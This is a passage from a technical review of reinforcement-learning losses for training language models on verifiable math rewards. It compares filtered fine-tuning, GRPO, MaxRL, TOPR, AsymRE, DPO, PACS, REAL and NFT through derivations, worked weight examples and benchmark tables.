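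The proofs cover only single choices from a short list, with a separate adjustable score for each action. They also assume infinitely many samples. The result about the trap depends heavily on this second assumption, because an infinite batch always contains the rare best action. If that action has a probability of 0.0005, as in one of the simulations, 1,000 rollouts will miss it about 61% of the time, and fitting that batch closely would make it rarer still. The theorem shows that a frozen batch isn't inherently harmful, but for a language model the advantage over fresh sampling depends on the batch containing the rare successes.

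### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

Xiong and colleagues tested filtered fine-tuning on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. They tuned every method separately, sampled 16 responses per test problem, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
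|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT came close to PPO despite its simplicity. RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping, came within a point of GRPO on both models. Because RAFT++ trains only on successes, only the upper clipping limit matters, and this limit restricts how closely the model can fit a single batch. Adding the ratios without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT, so the best supervised method here needed clipping, a stabilising technique from PPO.

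Xiong and colleagues tuned each method to its best performance, so the table compares final accuracy and, unlike the SuperHF sweeps, does not show how often runs failed.

The training curves show a difference in exploration. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy had fallen much faster. One reason is that making a sampled success more likely takes probability from all other responses, including correct ones the model didn't sample. GRPO also makes failures less likely, which gives probability back to other responses. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, kept entropy higher in the Llama runs and improved later training. That change added no failures to the data, so low entropy probably explains at least part of the slowdown.

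Training on incorrect responses can also do harm. The REINFORCE version in this experiment gave correct responses a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, without a baseline. If all four responses to a problem are wrong, the update lowers the probability of all four, with no correct response to reinforce. When Xiong and colleagues varied the algorithm's components one at a time, leaving out these problems produced the largest gain.

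Reinforce-Rej also leaves out problems where every response is correct. Leaving out only those problems did little for the reward, but leaving out both kinds gave a slightly higher reward and better-behaved entropy. This fits the earlier example in which repeated training on all-correct groups made a model lose one of its two methods by chance. Reinforce-Rej's accuracy is within 0.1 points of GRPO's, and its advantages are simplicity and, according to Xiong and colleagues, less drift from the starting model.

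Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores uniform groups, in which every response succeeds or every response fails, and that its normalisation matters little. One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives uniform groups a weight of zero, but it increased the drift and did not raise the reward. However, it also changes the weights in mixed groups, so the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of ignoring uniform groups. With one success in four, Reinforce-Rej gives the success +1 and each failure −1, whereas subtracting the average gives +1.5 and −0.5.

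### More weight on hard problems

In RAFT, each correct response is a training example, so a problem with four correct responses counts four times as much as a problem with one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) proposes averaging the SFT gradient over the correct responses to each problem, so that every solved problem counts equally. The identity between filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE implies that this average estimates $\nabla\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla p$.

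They call the method MaxRL, because $\log p$ is the log-likelihood of a correct answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. Cross-entropy would maximise this quantity directly if anyone could compute the sum. A series expansion connects it to pass@k:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the maximum-likelihood gradient, which is the gradient of pass@1. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with $N$ rollouts, the average over correct responses gives the first $N$ terms in expectation. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

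In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline. Each response gets the weight $(R_i-\bar R)/\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. In the example with two successes in eight rollouts, each correct response gets +3 and each wrong one gets −1, so this form also learns from failures. The baseline reduces noise but removes one term, so only the first $N-1$ terms remain.

For each method, the expected update on a problem is $\nabla p$ times a weight that depends on the success rate. The weights below are for groups of eight.

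| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL with baseline | Exact $\nabla\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 50 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives almost the same weight to a problem the model solves 2% of the time as to one it solves 90% of the time. MaxRL gives the harder problem six times as much weight as the easier one. With only eight rollouts, MaxRL is still far from the exact objective, which would give the harder problem 45 times as much.

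Exact cross-entropy is easy to compute in image classification, which allows a direct comparison with supervised learning. Tajwar and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet by sampling labels and rewarding correct ones. REINFORCE made little progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew and came close to ordinary cross-entropy training. Both methods learned from sampled labels with the same kind of reward, so REINFORCE's failure here comes from its objective rather than from learning by sampling. This counts against the sceptics' view that the difficulty lies mostly in the problem, although a single label is much easier to find by chance than a long proof.

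The other experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* had no exact supervised loss to compare with. A small model learning to navigate mazes did better using MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze than using the leave-one-out method with 128. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same grade-school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and leave-one-out reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, but their pass@k fell badly. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was the only method to improve consistently on the starting model's pass@k.

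Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. It improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k as GRPO, provided a perfect checker could pick out the correct answer.

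All of these runs used fresh rollouts and 0/1 rewards to compare quality and diversity, so they offer little evidence about how well MaxRL would work with stale data. The results do suggest that training towards a likelihood need not narrow a model's outputs as RAFT++ did.

### When every rollout fails

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no success. When that happens, filtered fine-tuning and MaxRL, like GRPO, provide no training signal from the problem. The model would need 114 rollouts to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

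Changing the loss barely affects the noise in the update relative to its average size. For a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of success, with eight rollouts at a 2% success rate, the standard deviation of the REINFORCE update is about 2.5 times its average size. The ratio is about 2.4 for leave-one-out, GRPO, MaxRL and filtered fine-tuning that averages over the successes. MaxRL takes a much larger step than REINFORCE when it finds a success, but its average step is larger by nearly the same factor. The calculation treats all successes as interchangeable, so it understates the noise in real training, where different correct solutions give different gradients.

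Larger batches average out some of this noise, and developers can also move rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, as *SERA* (2026) does for MaxRL. The paper shows that with a fixed number of rollouts $N$, MaxRL multiplies the gradient of $\log p$ by $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is 13% for eight rollouts at a 2% success rate and nearly 100% at 50%. Going from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance of finding a success at the 2% rate from 15% to 73%. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also adjusts the sampling budget during training, mainly for RAFT, and reports that this helps policy-gradient methods as well. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation in theory but leaves it untested because of a limited computing budget.

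A supervised loss also lets developers save a rare success and reuse it in later rounds without an importance ratio. However, a model that trains repeatedly on one solution may memorise it.

### What failures add, and why old ones are dangerous

As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains, the upper limit that makes old successes safe to reuse does not apply to old failures. Suppose correct responses earn +1 and wrong ones −1, and an earlier policy $\mu$ generated all of them. REINFORCE without an importance ratio then maximises

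$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The second sum has no lower limit, so the model can improve the objective indefinitely by making any one wrong response less and less likely. If a wrong response had a probability of 0.2 at sampling and has since fallen to 0.002, it would hardly appear in fresh rollouts. But it appears in the stale batch as often as before, and the update still pushes it down at almost full strength. These parameter changes can damage the model's other responses.

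*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* compares training methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 16 stored responses to each grade-school mathematics problem. REINFORCE improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most responses lacked the phrase meant to introduce the final answer. PPO avoided the collapse but soon stopped improving because most of the responses had moved outside its clipping range. Training only on correct responses was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

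That method, TOPR, gives correct responses a weight of +1, as SFT does, and wrong responses a weight of $-\min(\pi_\theta/\mu,1)$. In the example above, the failure's weight shrinks to −0.01, so a mistake the model no longer makes has little effect on training. Using ordinary importance ratios for all responses worked as well as TOPR under the usual limit on gradient size. But when that limit was loosened a hundredfold and failures made up 60% of the dataset, ordinary ratios raised the share of badly formed responses from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved accuracy.

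Accuracy peaked when successes made up about 10–20% of the effective training weight, and it declined markedly above 50%. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on successes, so their share is 100%. In a related test, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with failures. Over several rounds, accuracy on grade-school problems reached 79.6% with this method, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method worked less well in early rounds on harder problems, where successes were scarce.

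Training on failures seems to help more here than in the RAFT experiments, where GRPO led RAFT++ by less than a point. The models and datasets differ, but stale data may be part of the reason, since training only on the successes in one stored batch keeps the model close to the policy that generated them.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, make it safer to train on failed rollouts from an older version of the model by giving them less weight. Their method, AsymRE, weights each rollout by $R-V$, where $R$ is its reward and $V$ is a baseline that developers choose. If two of eight rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the usual baseline is the mean reward, 0.25. Each success then has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Lowering the baseline to 0.15 changes these weights to +0.85 and −0.15.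 Lowering it to zero gives failures no weight, which makes the method equivalent to filtered fine-tuning.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* interprets lowering the baseline as adding SFT on the old model's responses. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ from the group average adds $-\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$ to the loss for every rollout, correct or not. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) makes the same decomposition and argues that the extra term keeps the model within the range of responses that the data cover. It also argues that failures from an older policy are less worth learning from, since the current model may no longer make those mistakes.

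TOPR and AsymRE weight successes differently because they limit the influence of failures in different ways. In TOPR, each failure loses its influence as the model moves away from it, so TOPR can use many failures and works best with only 10–20% successes. AsymRE has no such mechanism, so it has to limit the influence of failures from the start by giving successes more weight. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested AsymRE independently and found a modest benefit. In one setting with stale rollouts, lowering the baseline raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.5%, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

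### One loss for fixed and generated data

If learning from rewards amounts to fitting a distribution of successful responses, developers can train on those responses and on ordinary text with one loss. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They give text from a fixed corpus a weight of 1, a correct rollout a weight of 1 divided by its group's success rate, and a failed rollout a weight of 0. In the eight-rollout example, each correct rollout gets a weight of 4. The rollout weights are those of MaxRL without its baseline, so none are negative.

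The loss also works on rollouts from another model, and training then moves the model towards the other model's successful responses. Generation and training can therefore run separately and synchronise only occasionally. The update is then no longer the current model's MaxRL gradient, but it has a well-defined target, as in RE(S).

Song and colleagues first trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on general text, reasoning puzzles with worked solutions, and puzzles with rewards. They trained some models on these in separate stages and gave others the worked solutions during the last part of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning. The best mixed schedules reached higher final accuracy than the best staged ones, but staged training was more accurate at intermediate computing budgets. Both groups used MaxRL, so this experiment tests the mixing and timing of data and does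 not compare a supervised loss with GRPO.

Combining fixed text and rollouts in a single loss is also not always best. Song and colleagues often got better results on one set of larger puzzles by normalising the two losses separately and adding them with a tuned coefficient. But the best coefficient varied between settings, so the main advantage of a single loss is that it needs less tuning.

### Whether fresh data limit forgetting

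A model can lose older abilities while it learns a new task. There is a theoretical reason to expect less forgetting when a model trains on its own successful rollouts than when it trains on someone else's solutions. Restricting the current model to its correct responses gives the policy closest to it among all policies that solve the problem every time. The distance, measured by $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\theta$ the current model, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the current model's success rate. It is 1.4 for a success rate of 25% and 3.9 for 2%. The distance is 13.8 for a policy that always gives one outside solution, if the current model assigns that solution a probability of one in a million.

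However, this applies only to the problems used in training. Other tasks use the same parameters, so an update that changes the model slightly on one task can change it a lot on another. Small changes can also add up to a large one over repeated rounds.

Song and colleagues' second experiment suggests that fresh rollouts are not enough to prevent forgetting. They trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with MaxRL. They first gave one version extra training on a corpus of web text, code and mathematics. For other versions, they mixed that corpus into the reinforcement learning as up to 5% of the tokens. The first version's loss on held-out text of the same kind ended higher than before the extra training, even though the mathematics rollouts came from recent copies of the model. The loss fell in every mixed version. Some of that improvement is unsurprising because those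 models kept training on similar text, but accuracy on a separate science test generally rose too. Mathematics accuracy hardly changed, while coding accuracy fell as the corpus's share of the tokens grew.

A KL penalty towards the starting model limited the rise in held-out loss, but no setting matched the overall results of mixing in fixed text, and the strongest penalty greatly reduced mathematics accuracy. With 2% fixed text, REINFORCE gave higher mathematics accuracy and less forgetting than MaxRL, but models trained with MaxRL solved more problems at least once in repeated attempts.

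The experiment does not directly test whether fresh rollouts help, because it does not compare them with stored ones at the same mathematics accuracy. In the controlled puzzle experiment, though, forgetting appeared before any reinforcement learning. Models trained on general text and then on worked puzzles lost more general ability than models trained on the two together, although both groups used an ordinary supervised loss on fixed data.

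## Treating the reward as a class label

Filtered fine-tuning either discards wrong responses or needs an extra rule to limit their influence. A classification loss gives every response a target, because the model predicts whether each one is right or wrong and the reward is the label.

The method predicts whether a response is right without training a separate classifier. It uses a log-ratio, which compares the probability the model gives the response with the probability an older copy of the model gives it. A high ratio counts as a prediction that the response is right. The model can therefore improve its predictions only by raising the probability of right responses relative to wrong ones.

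In one respect, treating the reward as a class label is closer to ordinary supervised learning than filtering is. A wrong response stays wrong after the next update, so its label never changes, and the prediction error always lies between −1 and 1. But the responses still come from a model that changes as it learns.

### Direct preference optimisation

The precedent is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains on pairs of responses to one prompt, where people preferred the response $y_w$ to the response $y_l$. The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, $p^*$, which is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescaled by $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

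$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A standard model of human choice puts the probability that people prefer $y_w$ at $\sigma(R_w-R_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The term with $Z$ cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in place of $p^*$ leaves a loss that anyone can compute:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

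DPO is logistic regression on log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues presented it as stable and computationally light because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The weight on each response's gradient starts at $\beta/2$ and never exceeds $\beta$.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If $\beta=0.1$ and training halves the probability of the preferred response while making the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.517. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse. Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in 2024. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. SFT, by contrast, directly penalises any fall in a target response's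 probability.

Long solutions are particularly vulnerable to this. If a right and a wrong solution share their first 900 tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens are the same in both and cancel, so the loss stays the same however unlikely the shared steps become.

Verifiable rewards let developers pair correct and wrong rollouts without human judgement. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, ran DPO repeatedly on fresh pairs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The resulting model averaged 48.9% on six tests, compared with 49.5% for GRPO and 48.3% for filtered fine-tuning. So a loss designed for fixed preference data comes close to GRPO, at least in final accuracy, when the data are fresh.

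### How PACS predicts the reward

*Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR*, which appeared in 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, drops the pairs and classifies each rollout. Its method, PACS, gives rollout $y_i$ a raw score equal to its scaled log-ratio, summed over all its tokens:

$$\hat r_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

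It then subtracts the average raw score of the other rollouts in the group, just as the leave-one-out method does with rewards:

$$\psi_i=\hat r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j$$

Finally it reads $\sigma(\psi_i)$ as the predicted probability that the rollout is correct, and applies binary cross-entropy with the reward as the label:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[R_i\log\sigma(\psi_i)+(1-R_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi_i)\big)\Big]$$

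The published runs used $\beta=1$ and also gave different weights to correct and wrong rollouts when one kind outnumbered the other.

Leave those class weights aside and differentiate the loss with the rollouts held fixed. Let $e_i=R_i-\sigma(\psi_i)$ be the prediction error. Each rollout's log-probability appears in its own score and in everyone else's, and collecting the terms gives the update

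$$\frac{\beta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(e_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This is the leave-one-out policy gradient with prediction errors in place of rewards. When the policy and the reference are identical, every score is zero and every predicted probability is 0.5, so $e_i=R_i-0.5$. The 0.5 cancels in the subtraction, leaving the ordinary leave-one-out advantage, so the update is exactly $\beta$ times the leave-one-out policy gradient. In the eight-rollout example, the weights are +0.857 and −0.286, as before.

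The two methods differ once the policy changes. Suppose the two correct rollouts have reached a score of +2 and the six wrong ones −0.67. The predictions are now fairly good, so the PACS weights shrink to +0.39 and −0.13, while leave-one-out would keep its original weights. What the classification form adds is therefore smaller steps on a problem as the model learns to separate right from wrong.

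The paper also describes the update as having lower variance than a policy gradient with a statistical baseline. It cannot have lower variance than a policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline when the policy equals the reference and $\beta=1$, because both methods then multiply the same gradients by the same numbers.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

One claimed advantage of PACS is that a group with no correct rollout still teaches the model something, whereas GRPO's advantages are all zero. In an all-wrong group, the weight on rollout $i$ is proportional to

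$$-\sigma(\psi_i)+\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(\psi_j)$$

Just after the reference is set equal to the policy, every $\sigma(\psi_i)$ is 0.5, and the weights are all zero because the gradients of the centred scores sum to zero. At that point PACS, like GRPO, gets no learning signal from the group.

Later the weights are no longer zero. If one of eight failed rollouts has a raw score of 1 and the rest have 0, that rollout gets a weight of −0.27 and the others get +0.04 each. The update pushes down the response that has gained the most since the reference was set, and pushes up the other seven wrong answers. If all eight rollouts were correct, the weights would be the same, since replacing every label of 0 with 1 adds the same constant to every error. So the update doesn't depend on whether the group succeeded or failed. It evens out the log-ratios, which pulls the model back towards the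 reference. That may help preserve variety, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the problem.

### The "actor" term

Because the model generates the rollouts, the exact gradient of the expected loss has a further term that accounts for how the parameters affect which responses the model writes. The paper calls this term the actor, after the part of an actor–critic algorithm that chooses actions, and attributes the policy's improvement to it. The term weights each response's log-probability gradient by the log-likelihood of its label, $\log\sigma(\psi_i)$ for a correct response and $\log(1-\sigma(\psi_i))$ for a wrong one.

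That weight measures how well the model predicted the reward, whatever the reward was. The table uses the paper's simplified formula for the combined weight, with $\beta=1$ and without centring.

| Response | Predicted probability of being correct | Actor weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as predicted | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, as predicted | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Correct, against prediction | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.40 |
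| Wrong, against prediction | 0.9 | −2.30 | −3.20 |

On average, only the differences between the weights matter, as with a baseline. The actor term treats a predictable failure and a predictable success alike. Even with the score term added, a predictable failure does better than a surprising success, the kind of rollout a reasoning model most needs to learn from. A model could lower this expected loss by writing responses that are easy to classify, including bad ones.

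Perhaps none of this affects the trained models. Automatic differentiation treats sampled responses as fixed data, so the usual code for a cross-entropy loss computes only the score term unless developers add the actor term. Without the actor term, PACS is the leave-one-out variant described above.

### Scores that keep growing

The paper reports that with a fixed reference, the raw scores can grow steadily during training, causing high variance and instability. The remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimiser's internal state, a procedure taken from earlier work on long RL runs.

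The growth follows from the loss, because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the score goes to infinity for a label of 1 or to minus infinity for a label of 0. Long responses also make large scores easy to reach. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.2% more likely, the response's raw score rises by about 2.

An appendix to the paper argues that the loss should keep the policy near the reference anyway. According to the argument, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

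$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[R])}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a score. For a response that earned its reward 90% of the time, the multiplier would be 9 at $\beta=1$. But a program that checks answers gives the same response the same reward every time. The multiplier is then infinite for a correct response and zero for a wrong one, so the formula provides no finite limit on how far the policy moves.

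This is fairly direct evidence that a supervised loss does not make training stable by itself. PACS has fixed labels and a well-understood loss, and it still needed a fix. Each reset also returns the scores to zero, where the score term is again a policy gradient (up to the class weights).

The training curves in the 2025 version support the same conclusion. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient norms stayed steady under PPO and GRPO, but under PACS they peaked at around 40 and remained high. The paper takes this as a sign of efficient learning, but PACS looks less stable by the definition Zheng and colleagues use, which requires smooth changes inside the model. PACS did avoid the low entropy of the PPO and GRPO runs.

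### What PACS achieved

The headline result for PACS in the 2025 version is 59.78% at pass@256, more than 13 points above both PPO and GRPO. The abstract attributes this score to AIME 2025, but the results table and the text give AIME 2024. The untrained model scored 62.55% on the same measure, so PACS reduced the original model's range, though by less than PPO and GRPO did. On AIME 2025, PACS ended above the untrained model.

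The revised version trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. These are the results for the smaller model, in per cent.

| Test | GRPO pass@1 | PACS pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | PACS pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93.91 | 94.80 | 99.43 | 99.49 |
| AMC 23 | 86.95 | 90.45 | 99.70 | 97.50 |
| AIME 2024 | 52.84 | 55.10 | 83.13 | 83.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.18 | 45.63 | 77.34 | 74.80 |
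| BeyondAIME | 24.39 | 27.16 | 57.58 | 62.10 |

PACS scores higher than GRPO on every test with a single attempt. With 64 attempts, GRPO scores higher on AMC 23 and AIME 2025, and the two tie on AIME 2024. AMC 23 has 40 problems, so the 2.2-point gap there is about one problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, GRPO leads on MATH500 with a single attempt, 95.15% to 95.09%.

The paper reports no repeated runs, but one of its comparisons is close to a repeated run. It tests a version of PACS that subtracts the average score of the whole group instead of the average of the other rollouts' scores. With eight rollouts, this multiplies every centred score by 7/8, so the version is exactly PACS with $\beta=0.875$ instead of 1 and should produce almost the same model. The pass@1 scores differ by less than 0.7 points on every test, but pass@64 on AIME 2025 moves from 74.80% to 79.03%.

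The paper attributes the differences between these versions to more precise credit assignment in leave-one-out, but ordinary variation between runs seems at least as likely. If so, PACS's lead of 0.9 to 5.5 points over GRPO at pass@1 is probably real for this setup. Its 2.5-point deficit at pass@64 on AIME 2025 is too small to mean much.

### REAL and the anchor at zero

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, propose a related method called REAL. It compares the policy with the copy that generated the current batch, so the reference moves forward with every batch and no separate reset is necessary. It also averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing:

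$$\bar s_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\rho_{i,t}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in rollout $i$, as in GRPO.

A softmax classification loss on these scores would compare every wrong response with every correct one. Like DPO, it would depend only on the gaps. Zhai and colleagues therefore add an anchor, a fixed score of zero, and compare each side with that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REAL}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{correct}}e^{-\bar s_i/\tau}\Big)+\log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{wrong}}e^{\bar s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

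The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. Correct responses now have their own target, a score above zero.

The anchor discourages likelihood displacement but doesn't rule it out. In the eight-rollout example with $\tau=0.5$, if the correct responses fall to a score of −0.1 and the wrong ones to −0.3, the loss without the anchor falls from 2.56 to 2.20. With the anchor, the part of the loss for correct responses rises from 1.10 to 1.24, but the part for wrong responses falls by more, so the total still falls from 3.04 to 2.69. In the experiments, removing the anchor reduced average accuracy from 52.6% to 51.4% but did not destabilise training.

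On the first step of each batch, all scores are zero, so the weights depend only on $\tau$ and the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. Each correct rollout gets $(1/\tau)/(1+2)=+0.667$ and each wrong one gets $-(1/\tau)/(1+6)=-0.286$. These are the weights of REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.30 instead of 0.25, multiplied by 0.95. REAL's first step on each batch is therefore also very close to a policy-gradient step.

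Unlike GRPO's weights, REAL's do not become zero when all eight rollouts in a group receive the same reward. Each rollout gets a weight of −0.222 if all are wrong and +0.222 if all are right, and the published algorithm does not remove such groups. On fresh data, these equal weights mostly add noise. Leaving out the all-wrong groups might help REAL, as it helped REINFORCE in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

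### GRPO's ratio and REAL's bound

The main theoretical argument for REAL concerns the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the exponential of a token's log-ratio, by which GRPO multiplies that token's gradient. If a token in a correct response has become less likely since sampling, it gets a smaller push, although it seems to need a larger one. If a token in a wrong response has tripled in probability, it gets three times the weight. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because GRPO clips tokens in wrong responses only when they have become much less likely. In REAL, no rollout's weight can exceed $1/\tau$, which is 2 at the usual setting.

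Zhai and colleagues measured how often the ratio fell outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. It did so for only 0.54% of tokens in correct responses and 0.58% in wrong ones. Tokens with ratios above 1.2 made up 0.34% of those in wrong responses and had an average ratio of 1.36. They therefore contributed about 0.5% of the ratio weight on wrong responses, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such tokens dominate the update. The measurement isn't conclusive, because rare tokens can have large gradients and an average can hide a few extreme ratios. GRPO also needs the ratio to correct for stale rollouts.

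In normal training, REAL's weights hardly change from their first-step values within a batch. Even if every token in both correct responses became 5% more likely, an enormous change for a long response, the weights of those responses would fall only from 0.667 to 0.645. REAL therefore behaves like a likelihood loss with constant positive and negative weights and no importance ratio, so the ceiling of $1/\tau$ probably has little effect on its results.

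The paper presents the temperature experiments as support for the bound. At $\tau=0.1$, where the bound is 10, training was unstable and collapsed early. Yet the results table lists 52.3% accuracy for that setting, higher than the 51.5% for the stable run at $\tau=1$. These results are compatible if the 52.3% comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, but then the table doesn't show how the run ended.

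The scores are average pass@1 percentages on six mathematics tests. The models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions, and the column headings name the training problems. TRPA is a DPO-style method for verifiable rewards.

| Method | 1.5B, DeepScaleR | 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 7B, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6 | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 47.3 | 59.2 |
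| DAPO | 45.9 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| TRPA | 47.0 | 47.9 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 51.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| REAL | 52.6 | 52.3 | 63.2 |

The paper emphasises REAL's lead over DAPO, which is 6.7 points on the smaller model. GSPO, the Qwen team's method, is only 0.7 to 1.7 points behind REAL, and it beats REAL on one of the six tests in the first column and three in the second. Replacing REAL's softmax loss with plain binary cross-entropy gave 50.4%, better than DAPO but worse than GSPO. Treating the reward as a label is therefore not enough to beat a good policy-gradient method. REAL and GSPO both average log-ratios over whole responses, and that may matter more than whether the loss is a classification loss.

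The evidence on collapse is more favourable to REAL. Over 1,400 training steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed under GRPO and grew out of control under DAPO, but stayed steady under REAL. Adding a KL penalty made no significant difference.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), starts from the observation that the policy that generated the batch is a mixture of its correct and wrong responses. If its success rate on a problem is $r$, then

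$$\pi_{\text{old}}=r\,\pi^+ +(1-r)\,\pi^-$$

where $\pi^+$ is the old policy restricted to correct responses and $\pi^-$ the old policy restricted to wrong ones. The aim is to learn $\pi^+$. Filtered fine-tuning does this from the correct responses alone. But the equation also says what $\pi^-$ must be if the model $\pi_\theta$ is a good copy of $\pi^+$, so the wrong responses can be used to check the model. With $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the negative log-likelihood of a wrong response, apart from a constant, is

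$$-\log\frac{1-r\rho}{1-r}$$

This is maximum-likelihood training on failures, with no reward multiplier. It also solves the earlier problem with old failures. At $r=0.25$, the loss on a wrong response cannot fall below −0.29, however unlikely the response becomes. When $\rho$ has dropped to 0.01, the weight on that response is under 1% of its starting value, so NFT soon stops lowering the probability of mistakes the model no longer makes.

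In the other direction, as $\rho$ approaches 4, the logarithm's argument approaches zero and the penalty grows without bound. Chen and colleagues warn that this can cause training to collapse, so they put a floor $\epsilon$ under the fraction. Their default is $\epsilon=1$, which removes the extra penalty for any wrong token that has become more likely. Values near zero, which follow the derivation more closely, gave worse results. The formula holds for whole responses, but they apply it to individual tokens because the whole-response version was numerically unstable.

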